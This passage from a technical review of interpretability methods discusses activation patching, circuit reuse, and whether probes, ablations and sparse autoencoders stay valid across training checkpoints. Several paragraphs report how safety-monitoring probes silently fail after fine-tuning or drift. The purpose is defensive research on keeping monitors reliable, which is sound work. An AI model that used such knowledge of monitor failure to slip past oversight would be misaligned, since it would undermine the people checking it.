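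Tanyel and Ayvaz then trained the DAS directions to match the effect of changing the whole input, rather than to make the source's answer as likely as possible. Across fourteen models, this removed most of the excess just before the output, so the training objective had caused most of that excess. They recommend comparing every learned direction with a patch of the whole state at the same place. But this check alone would miss the illusion in the three-unit network, where patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as patching the whole layer.

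### What a successful patch carries

A patch can also succeed for a reason other than the one the researcher assumes. Keeman took activations from texts that name an emotion and patched them into runs on the vignettes, at the position where the model is about to name the emotion. At the best layers of three models, the patch succeeded in 7 of the 8 pairs whose texts expressed the same emotion and in all 17 pairs whose texts expressed different ones. Keeman concludes that the patch carries only a general signal that the text is emotional, and that the model then identifies the specific emotion from the vignette.

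The difference between the two success rates is weak evidence for this, because if exactly one of a model's 25 patches failed, it had a 32% chance of being one of the 8.

A more serious problem is that the paper's description of success conflicts with its conclusion. When the source text and the vignette share an emotion, a correct answer could come from either the patch or the vignette. When the emotions differ, we can tell these cases apart, but only if we know which emotion the model named. The paper describes success as a shift towards the source's emotion, which would mean that the patch carried the emotion's identity. But Keeman's conclusion requires the model to have named the vignette's emotion.

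A shift towards the source's emotion would also be unsurprising in late layers, where the patch may already contain the answer, as with the Value Fetcher heads. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that replacing the whole state after the last layer reproduces the source's output exactly. Counting how many answers match the source, the vignette or neither would show which interpretation is right. Patching from an unemotional text would show whether the patch has to come from an emotional one.

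Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) used controls of this kind in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*. They recorded the outputs of attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B while it reasoned step by step through maths problems, then patched the heads' outputs into runs where it answered immediately. This moved the model's output towards what it produced after reasoning. Patching from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, and random activations didn't have this effect. Some of what the heads carry is therefore not specific to the problem, and only the additional effect of patching from the same problem can be evidence that they carry information about it.

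### An average circuit that no prompt uses

Whether a model uses the same set of components on different inputs is a question about circuits. Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, which can hide differences between them. Suppose we find a separate circuit of five heads for each of ten prompts:

| Prompts | Heads in each prompt's circuit |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | A, B, C, D and one head that no other prompt uses |
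| 4–6 | A, B, C, E and one head that no other prompt uses |
| 7–9 | A, B, D, E and one head that no other prompt uses |
| 10 | A, B and three heads that no other prompt uses |

Only heads A and B appear in all ten circuits. C, D and E each appear in six, and every other head appears in one. If all the heads in a circuit matter equally, A, B, C, D and E have the highest average importance, but no prompt uses all five. The average circuit made up of these heads includes four of the five heads in each of nine prompts' circuits and two of the five in the other's. That is 76% on average, so it looks like a good description of the task.

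### Circuits within and between tasks

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measured how much circuits vary between prompts and between tasks. It used six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, the naming task from the previous section, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. It tested five models, which were versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 with up to 4 billion weights.

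For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every component affected the answer, and took the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit consists of the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. They did this with attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and again with individual MLP neurons. They then calculated three scores:

reuse = average share of a prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit

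necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the task circuit) / normal accuracy

specificity gap = drop in accuracy without the task's own circuit − average drop without another task's circuit

The random set comes from outside the task circuit and has the same size and mix of component types. Suppose a model's accuracy is normally 100%. Removing the random set lowers it to 90%, and removing the task circuit lowers it to 30%. Necessity is then 60%. If removing other tasks' circuits lowers accuracy to 32% on average, the specificity gap is 70 − 68 = 2 percentage points, so the circuit matters but is hardly specific to the task.

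Li and Subramani estimated importance with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, and removed components by setting them to zero. Replacing components with their averages instead gave similar results.

| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 56% | 11% | 49% | 50% |
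| Specificity gap, percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Researchers have concluded that circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent across prompts but not specific to a task, while circuits of neurons are task-specific but vary across prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of sparse autoencoder features behaved much like circuits of neurons.

The size of the circuits explains part of this contrast. A prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B is limited to 24 components, which can be attention heads or MLP blocks, and almost all of those EAP-IG selected on addition were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 24 share at least 22, so high reuse was almost unavoidable.

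Low reuse is compatible with a small, stable group of important neurons. The top 10% of neurons is between 23,000 and 35,000 per prompt. If the only important neurons were the same 1,000 on every prompt and the rest of the top 10% varied, reuse would be only 3% or 4%. Reuse was also low in the top 1%, but that is still more than 2,000 neurons, and Yao and colleagues found groups of only a few dozen for verb agreement. Removing the recurring neurons also reduced the models' accuracy by about half, beyond the effect of removing a random set.

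The naming task is an exception. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani removed the 256 features that recurred in at least half the prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they removed each prompt's most important features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20 nats. They infer that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. However, the prompt-specific sets were at least four times as large as the shared set, which may account for some of the drop.

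The circuit one finds also depends on the method. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Changing the method thus changed the circuit more than changing the task did. A comparison between input regimes therefore needs a single method throughout and a noise floor.

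### Reuse during the training of OLMo-2-1B

Li and Subramani also measured reuse at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They treated heads and MLP blocks as the components and used a stricter task circuit, which includes only components that appear in at least 95% of the prompts' circuits. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens, and for the rest of the main training stage reuse was at most 26% on any task.

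The early consistency may have arisen because a few components dominated the model's predictions on any prompt. It can't come from a stable way of solving all these tasks, because the model's accuracy on addition, the science questions and the colour questions was still near chance. Low accuracy also makes it hard to measure whether a component is necessary for these tasks.

The naming task gives clearer results. When its circuit included the top 30% of components instead of the top 10%, necessity was 50% to 70% from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage. After a short final stage with selected data and a falling learning rate, necessity was 9% to 13%. The model may have begun using different components for the task, or more of them. Reuse can't distinguish between these possibilities because it compares prompts within one checkpoint, so a task circuit could have the same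 reuse at two checkpoints and contain entirely different components.

### Heads shared by related sentences

When circuits for unrelated tasks overlap, they may share little more than general-purpose components. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani's six task circuits all shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. To show that two inputs share a more specific mechanism, a researcher also needs a control task that shouldn't use it.

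Kumon and Yanaka (2026) included such a control in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*. They studied sentences in which a word such as "who" fills a gap later in the sentence. "The man knows who the teacher liked" can end there, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" needs another word, such as "her". They patched one component at a time between such pairs and measured how far the model's preference moved from one ending to the other.

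In Pythia 1B, the same few heads, particularly L7·H5, L7·H6 and L9·H2, had large effects across seven constructions of this kind. The control, which asked for the country of a capital city, showed a different pattern. Amplifying the identified components also made the model better at judging which sentences are grammatical, which is much better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap alone.

These heads may also work on other kinds of sentences. If both studies number heads in the same way, L7·H5 is also one of the heads that Ji and colleagues traced in the bracket circuit. Kumon and Yanaka also studied eight contexts that allow words such as "any" and "ever", including negation, questions and conditionals. The important components varied with the context, so inputs in the same grammatical category don't necessarily share a mechanism.

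When distributed alignment search (DAS) was tested on sentences whose vocabulary didn't appear in its training data, its results changed considerably. Ordinary activation patching, which involves no training, gave consistent results. A direction that DAS finds on one kind of input may therefore fit only that kind.

Two constructions can also start using the same mechanism at different points in training. Kumon and Yanaka compared embedded questions, as in the example with "who", with pseudo-clefts such as "Who the dancer is listening to is", which are about 15 times rarer in a collection of English sentences. When they patched the residual stream at different checkpoints, the effects were close to their final size by step 4,000 for embedded questions, but still below it at step 10,000 for pseudo-clefts. Someone who looked only at an early checkpoint could mistake this difference in timing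 for a lasting difference in mechanism.

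## Which notion of sameness a stability claim needs

OpenCoder's carrier neurons and the heads in Pythia's naming circuit kept changing while performance stayed about the same. Whether this counts as stability depends on the claim. Five similar-sounding claims each need different evidence.

### Five claims and their tests

"The layer's representation is stable" is a claim about how the layer arranges its inputs, so it requires the geometry to stay the same. It doesn't imply that particular units or features are stable, as the four-input example showed.

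The claim that "a probe trained earlier still reads the property" depends on the layer's coordinates. A linear probe is a fixed set of weights over the layer's neurons, plus a threshold, so it keeps working only if the feature keeps roughly the same direction and strength. A researcher can test the claim by running the old probe unchanged on the later checkpoint. If it fails, training a new probe on that checkpoint helps explain why. If the new probe works, the layer still encodes the property, but in a different direction or at a different strength. If the new probe also fails, the information is gone or a linear probe can no longer read it.

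The claim that an edit or ablation found earlier still works requires the causal effect to be the same. The same intervention, on the same units or direction, must change the output as it did before, and by more than a random intervention of the same size.

The claim that "the network still computes the answer in the same way" requires each step to keep its role in the circuit, though every unit and direction may change. As with verb agreement, the steps have to be described specifically enough that a network could get the right answer without matching the description.

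A claim that the boundary between two components is stable is about the relation between them. For example, the claim that an agent's goals stay separate from its planning can be true even if both components change completely, as long as they remain as separate as before.

| Claim | What must stay the same | Suitable test | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's representation is stable | The layer's geometry, apart from changes named in advance | Procrustes distance between the checkpoints on the same inputs | A distance too large for sampling variation to explain |
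| An old probe still reads the property | The feature's direction and strength in the layer's own coordinates | The old probe, unchanged, on labelled examples at the new checkpoint | The probe's accuracy falls clearly below its earlier level |
| An old edit or ablation still works | The causal effect of the same units or direction | The same intervention, compared with a random one of equal size | The effect reverses, or is no larger than the random one's |
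| The network computes the answer in the same way | The role of each step in the circuit | Path patching of every step, with a description fixed in advance | A step runs through components that don't fit the description |
| Two components remain separate | The overlap and cross-effects between them | Finding both components again at each checkpoint and intervening on each | Overlap or cross-effects grow by more than the noise floor |

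The same tests can compare two kinds of input at a single checkpoint. The "old" probe or ablation is then the one found on the first kind of input.

### Why one claim doesn't establish another

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two unrelated properties, y and z, each equal to 1 or −1 on every input. At the early checkpoint, the activations are (z, y), and later layers read z from the first neuron and y from the second. During training, the directions that write the properties and the weights that read them rotate together by 90 degrees. The activations become (−y, z), and later layers read z from the second neuron and y, with its sign reversed, from the first.

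The network computes exactly what it did before, and the distances between inputs are unchanged, so CKA is 1. But the old probe for z reads the first neuron, which now contains −y, so the probe is right only half the time. The old ablation fails too, because setting the first neuron to zero used to remove z but now removes y.

An ablation can also fail while the old probe keeps working. Suppose z is 0 or 1, unit A has the value z, unit B is always 0, and the output is A + B. Setting A to 0 removes the answer. Later, training changes B's weights so that it computes ReLU(z − A). While A equals z, B stays at 0, so all the activations are the same as before. But setting A to 0 now makes B equal z, and the output doesn't change. If further training makes A always 0, the network still outputs z through B, but the old probe on A fails too.

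The table compares these two cases with four others. It applies when the probe's threshold is zero and the network runs on ordinary inputs without intervention.

| What changes during training | Layer geometry | Old probe | Old ablation | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writing direction and its reader rotate together | Same | Fails | Fails | Same |
| Another unit becomes a backup | Same | Works | Fails | Same |
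| Later layers stop using the property | Same | Works | Fails | Different |
| A ReLU neuron shrinks tenfold and its output weight grows tenfold | Different | Works | Works | Same |
| A tanh neuron's input and output weights all change sign | Same | Fails | Works | Same |
| A different circuit writes the same answer to the last layer | Same | Works | Works | Different |

None of the four criteria guarantees another, because for any two of them, some row satisfies the first and violates the second. The tanh neuron shows why edits and ablations need separate tests. Setting its activation to zero removes the same contribution as before, but adding a fixed amount to its activation now pushes the output in the opposite direction.

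Some of these combinations occur in trained networks. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five copies of a small two-layer transformer on strings of brackets, with different seeds but the same input and output weights. He then aligned the other four copies with the first. Three of the four gave almost exactly the same outputs as the first, but the effects of ablating ten components in the first copy predicted the effects in the others with correlations of only 0.52 to 0.69. The copies were trained separately, so the result doesn't show how often ablation effects change within one training run.

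*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) describes information that a network contains but hardly uses. Dingeto added a training term that kept chosen content readable by linear probes. New probes read the content reliably, but patching the activations that contained it barely changed the model's behaviour. A working probe therefore doesn't show that an edit to the same direction would work.

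### Reusing a probe at later checkpoints

How long an old probe keeps working varies greatly between studies. In Dingeto's experiments on small models, probes fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training, but the information was still there. Dingeto ran the same inputs through both versions of the model and fitted an affine map between their activations, without using labels. With this map, the old probes worked as well as they had originally in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Recovering the rest required also stretching the space, in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions, so the rotation example describes only part of what training does to a layer.

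When a model loses information, newly trained probes lose accuracy too. Dingeto found this in models trained to move their activations closer to reconstructions of those activations, although the models predicted text as well as before.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes that developers might use to monitor a model for safety problems. Most of the old probes still worked after quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Fine-tuning a small number of added weights often made them fail, though this varied a lot from probe to probe. The property a probe was trained to detect usually remained readable from the activations, and realigning the activations without labels sometimes repaired the old probe. Duan recommends testing probes again after any change to the weights, because a probe's output doesn't show that it has failed.

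The same problem affects sparse autoencoders (SAEs). McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70M training run. An SAE trained at one checkpoint explained 91% of the variance in that checkpoint's activations but −86% at the other, which is much worse than always predicting the average activation. After McCann rotated the activations to fit, the SAE explained 73%.

The size of the rotation indicates how far a typical direction had turned. McCann measured it as ‖R − I‖, the distance between the rotation R and leaving everything in place, which was 16.81 in this layer of 512 dimensions. Since ‖R − I‖² = 2 × 512 − 2 tr(R), where tr(R) is the sum of R's diagonal entries, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version is

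tr(R)/512 = 1 − 16.81²/1,024 ≈ 0.72

For runs with different seeds, ‖R − I‖ was about 32, which corresponds to an average cosine of 0. Directions therefore stay related within a run, but not closely enough for the old SAE to work.

McCann's result doesn't show that the individual features were preserved. In the small bracket network, SAEs also explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well even if its features no longer fire on the right inputs. When McCann compared firing patterns across seeds in Pythia-70M, their average correlation after rotation was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer.

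Some probes last much longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a language model would do on benchmarks. Probes trained on Apertus-8B at step 400,000 still scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000 (0.5 is chance). In general, probes from early checkpoints scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on later ones. But the score of a probe that worked by making small changes to the model's weights fell from 0.67 to 0.56, presumably because those changes no longer suited the later checkpoint's weights.

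These probes were never very accurate, and what they predict may depend on broad properties such as how hard a question is. If many directions carry such a property, a probe can lose some of them and still do fairly well. The studies also differ in model, type of probe and stage of training, so we can't tell which of these explains why their results differ. A researcher can't assume that a probe will still work at a new checkpoint, but testing it there on labelled examples takes little work.

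Laubrock standardised the activations at each of two checkpoints separately, trained a probe on each, applied each probe to the other checkpoint, and averaged the losses in performance. Because of the standardisation, his test supports a claim only about the direction. A monitor with a fixed threshold could still fail if the activations had grown or shifted.

The inputs also have to stay the same. Laubrock applied a probe for AI-written newspaper text to short chat messages in the same model, and the probe tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. If someone trains a probe on newspaper text at one checkpoint and tests it on chats at another, a failure may be due entirely to the change in text.

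*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a procedure that applies several of these safeguards to a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The probe is trained on 1,600 statements on four subjects, such as translations and facts about cities. The procedure keeps only the layers where the probe scores at least 0.95 on its training data, then checks those layers on new statements. After these checks, it applies the unchanged probe to fine-tuned versions of the model and measures how far the probe's scores have drifted.

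### AlphaZero and the Sokoban agent

Studies of game-playing agents have mostly trained a new probe at each checkpoint. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, followed human chess concepts through a million training steps of AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. The concepts included whether a player can capture the opponent's queen, and the overall score that another chess program, Stockfish 8, gives a position. For every concept, layer and checkpoint, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on positions from human games. They scored probes for numerical concepts by

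r² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the concept's value in a position, ĉ is the probe's prediction and c̄ is the average value. Stockfish's score was hardly readable early on, became much more so after step 16,000, and levelled off at about step 128,000. From step 64,000, r² was above 0.75 in layers beyond the tenth. A second training run gave very similar results.

The positions and concept values were the same at every checkpoint, so any change in r² came from a change in AlphaZero. But each checkpoint had its own new probe, so the results show when a concept was readable, not whether it kept its direction. In the rotation example, a new probe would score perfectly at both checkpoints. Applying each checkpoint's probe to the other checkpoints would test whether the direction persisted.

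A probe may also be able to read a concept that the network did little to compute. To check for this, McGrath and colleagues trained control probes on the raw board. These probes could count each side's pieces, so reading the count from AlphaZero's layers is no evidence that the network had learned anything. Laubrock found the same problem with language models. On the short chats, a classifier that used only word frequencies separated human from AI messages slightly better than the typical probe on a model's activations. A property that can be read directly from the input will probably remain readable at every checkpoint, however the network's components change.

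McGrath and colleagues also point out that a probe can't show whether AlphaZero uses a concept. They examined use indirectly, by predicting AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from the concepts. Early in training, the evaluation depended mostly on the pieces each side had, while king safety and mobility became important much later. This is evidence about AlphaZero's behaviour, because they calculated the concepts from the board and not from AlphaZero's activations.

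Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did test causal effects. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the level impossible. They trained probes to predict, for every square, from which direction the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's plan.

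They then added the probes' directions to the trained agent's activations to make it take a longer route than it otherwise would. An edit counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the longer route. Edits to the agent's own path succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar size. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. In the finished agent, these directions therefore have the effect one would expect of a plan.

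Bush and colleagues also trained new probes at each of 50 checkpoints from the first fifth of training, and counted how many more of 1,000 levels the agent solved if it had to wait five steps before moving. The better the probes could read the plan, the more the agent gained from the extra time. This links the representation to behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent represented the plan along the same directions throughout, or that an edit found at one checkpoint would work at another. To test this, one would have to apply the finished agent's directions to the earlier checkpoints.

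The Sokoban probes predict the agent's own future moves, so the right answers change as the agent learns, a complication the AlphaZero study avoids. If a better player's moves are easier to predict from the board, the probes could improve even if the agent represented its plans no better. For the finished agent, Bush and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on the board alone. Making this comparison at every checkpoint would show how much of the improvement comes from the agent's activations.

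### When two components start to share units

Tracking an agent's goals and planning individually isn't enough to show that they remain separate. Suppose the agent represents its goals with units {1, 2, 3} and its planning with units {4, 5, 6}. At a later checkpoint, the goal units are {1, 2, 4} and the planning units are {3, 4, 5}. Each set has kept two of its three units, so a researcher who checked them one at a time would find them equally stable. But unit 3 has moved from goals to planning, and both sets now contain unit 4.

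The Jaccard overlap between the goal units and the planning units rose from 0 at the first checkpoint to 1/5 at the second. The overlap can also stay the same when both sets change completely. If the goal units became {4, 5, 6} and the planning units {1, 2, 3}, neither set would have kept any of its members, but the overlap would still be 0.

As with Wilam's carrier sets, the researcher has to compare the overlap with its noise floor and with the overlap expected by chance. Even an accurate overlap can mislead, because a shared unit may have so little weight that it hardly matters, or a planning unit may come to depend on a goal unit's activity while the sets remain separate. The researcher therefore also has to intervene on each component at each checkpoint and measure the effect on the other.

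Ablating the goal units is a poor test here because an agent needs a goal to plan, so removing them would disrupt planning even if the two components were completely distinct. A better test is to replace one goal with another and see whether the agent can still plan. Suppose an agent normally reaches its target in 90% of levels at both checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, changing the goal units sends it to a different target, which it reaches in 88% of levels. At the second, the same kind of change makes it head for the new target but reach it in only 60%. The cross-effect on planning has grown from 2 to 30 percentage points. To measure the effect in the other direction, one would edit the plan and count how often the agent pursues a different goal.

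Bush and colleagues' edits come close to this second measurement. When the agent followed the longer route and still solved the level, the edit had changed its plan but not its goal. This suggests that the trained agent's plan can be changed independently of its goal, at least on the levels they designed. They didn't look for separate goal units, so how a goal affects planning remains unknown. It is also unknown whether the separation was the same earlier in training.

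Some concepts can't be fully separated. In Sokoban, the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it, so any edit that adds a push should also add a step. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example from chess, where changing whether a player can capture the queen may also change whether the king is in check. Before using cross-effects as evidence about a boundary, a researcher has to subtract those that follow from the rules of the task.

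### One correct notion or several

One could argue that these claims all approximate a single correct notion of sameness. McCann's treatment of weights suggests one. He regards two sets of weights as the same model if they differ only by symmetries, such as reordering the neurons or rotating the residual stream, because their observable behaviour is identical. On this view, nothing changed in the rotation example, and the old probe failed only because it relied on arbitrary coordinates. A single notion would also prevent researchers from trying several criteria and reporting whichever one their component passed.

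But the coordinates matter to someone who monitors the network with the old probe. The probe no longer works, and knowing that the network is the same up to a rotation helps only if they can find the rotation.

Two trained networks also almost never match exactly, even after correcting for symmetries. McCann decided in advance that no weight matrix should differ by a mean squared error of more than 0.001. After his best alignment, the largest difference between his bracket networks was 0.26 to 0.30, so by this standard they would all be different, although most of them behaved almost identically. Calling them the same requires a looser tolerance, and the right one depends on the purpose of the comparison.

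Causal role is another candidate for the one correct notion of sameness, but whether the successive heads in Pythia had the same role depends on how broadly one describes that role. The right description depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

Barez and colleagues divide interpretability research into six orientations with different goals. Researchers with a pragmatic orientation want useful safety interventions, so it may be enough for them that a particular probe or edit keeps working. Those with an ambitious orientation want a complete account of the network's mechanisms, so even if every probe still works, they have to check whether the computation stayed the same.

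The case for several notions is therefore stronger, but the worry about choosing among them after the fact is justified. As with circuit descriptions, the remedy is to choose the claim and its test before comparing the checkpoints. If an old probe then fails, the claim about that probe is false, even if a new probe works perfectly. The researcher can still report separately that the property remained readable.
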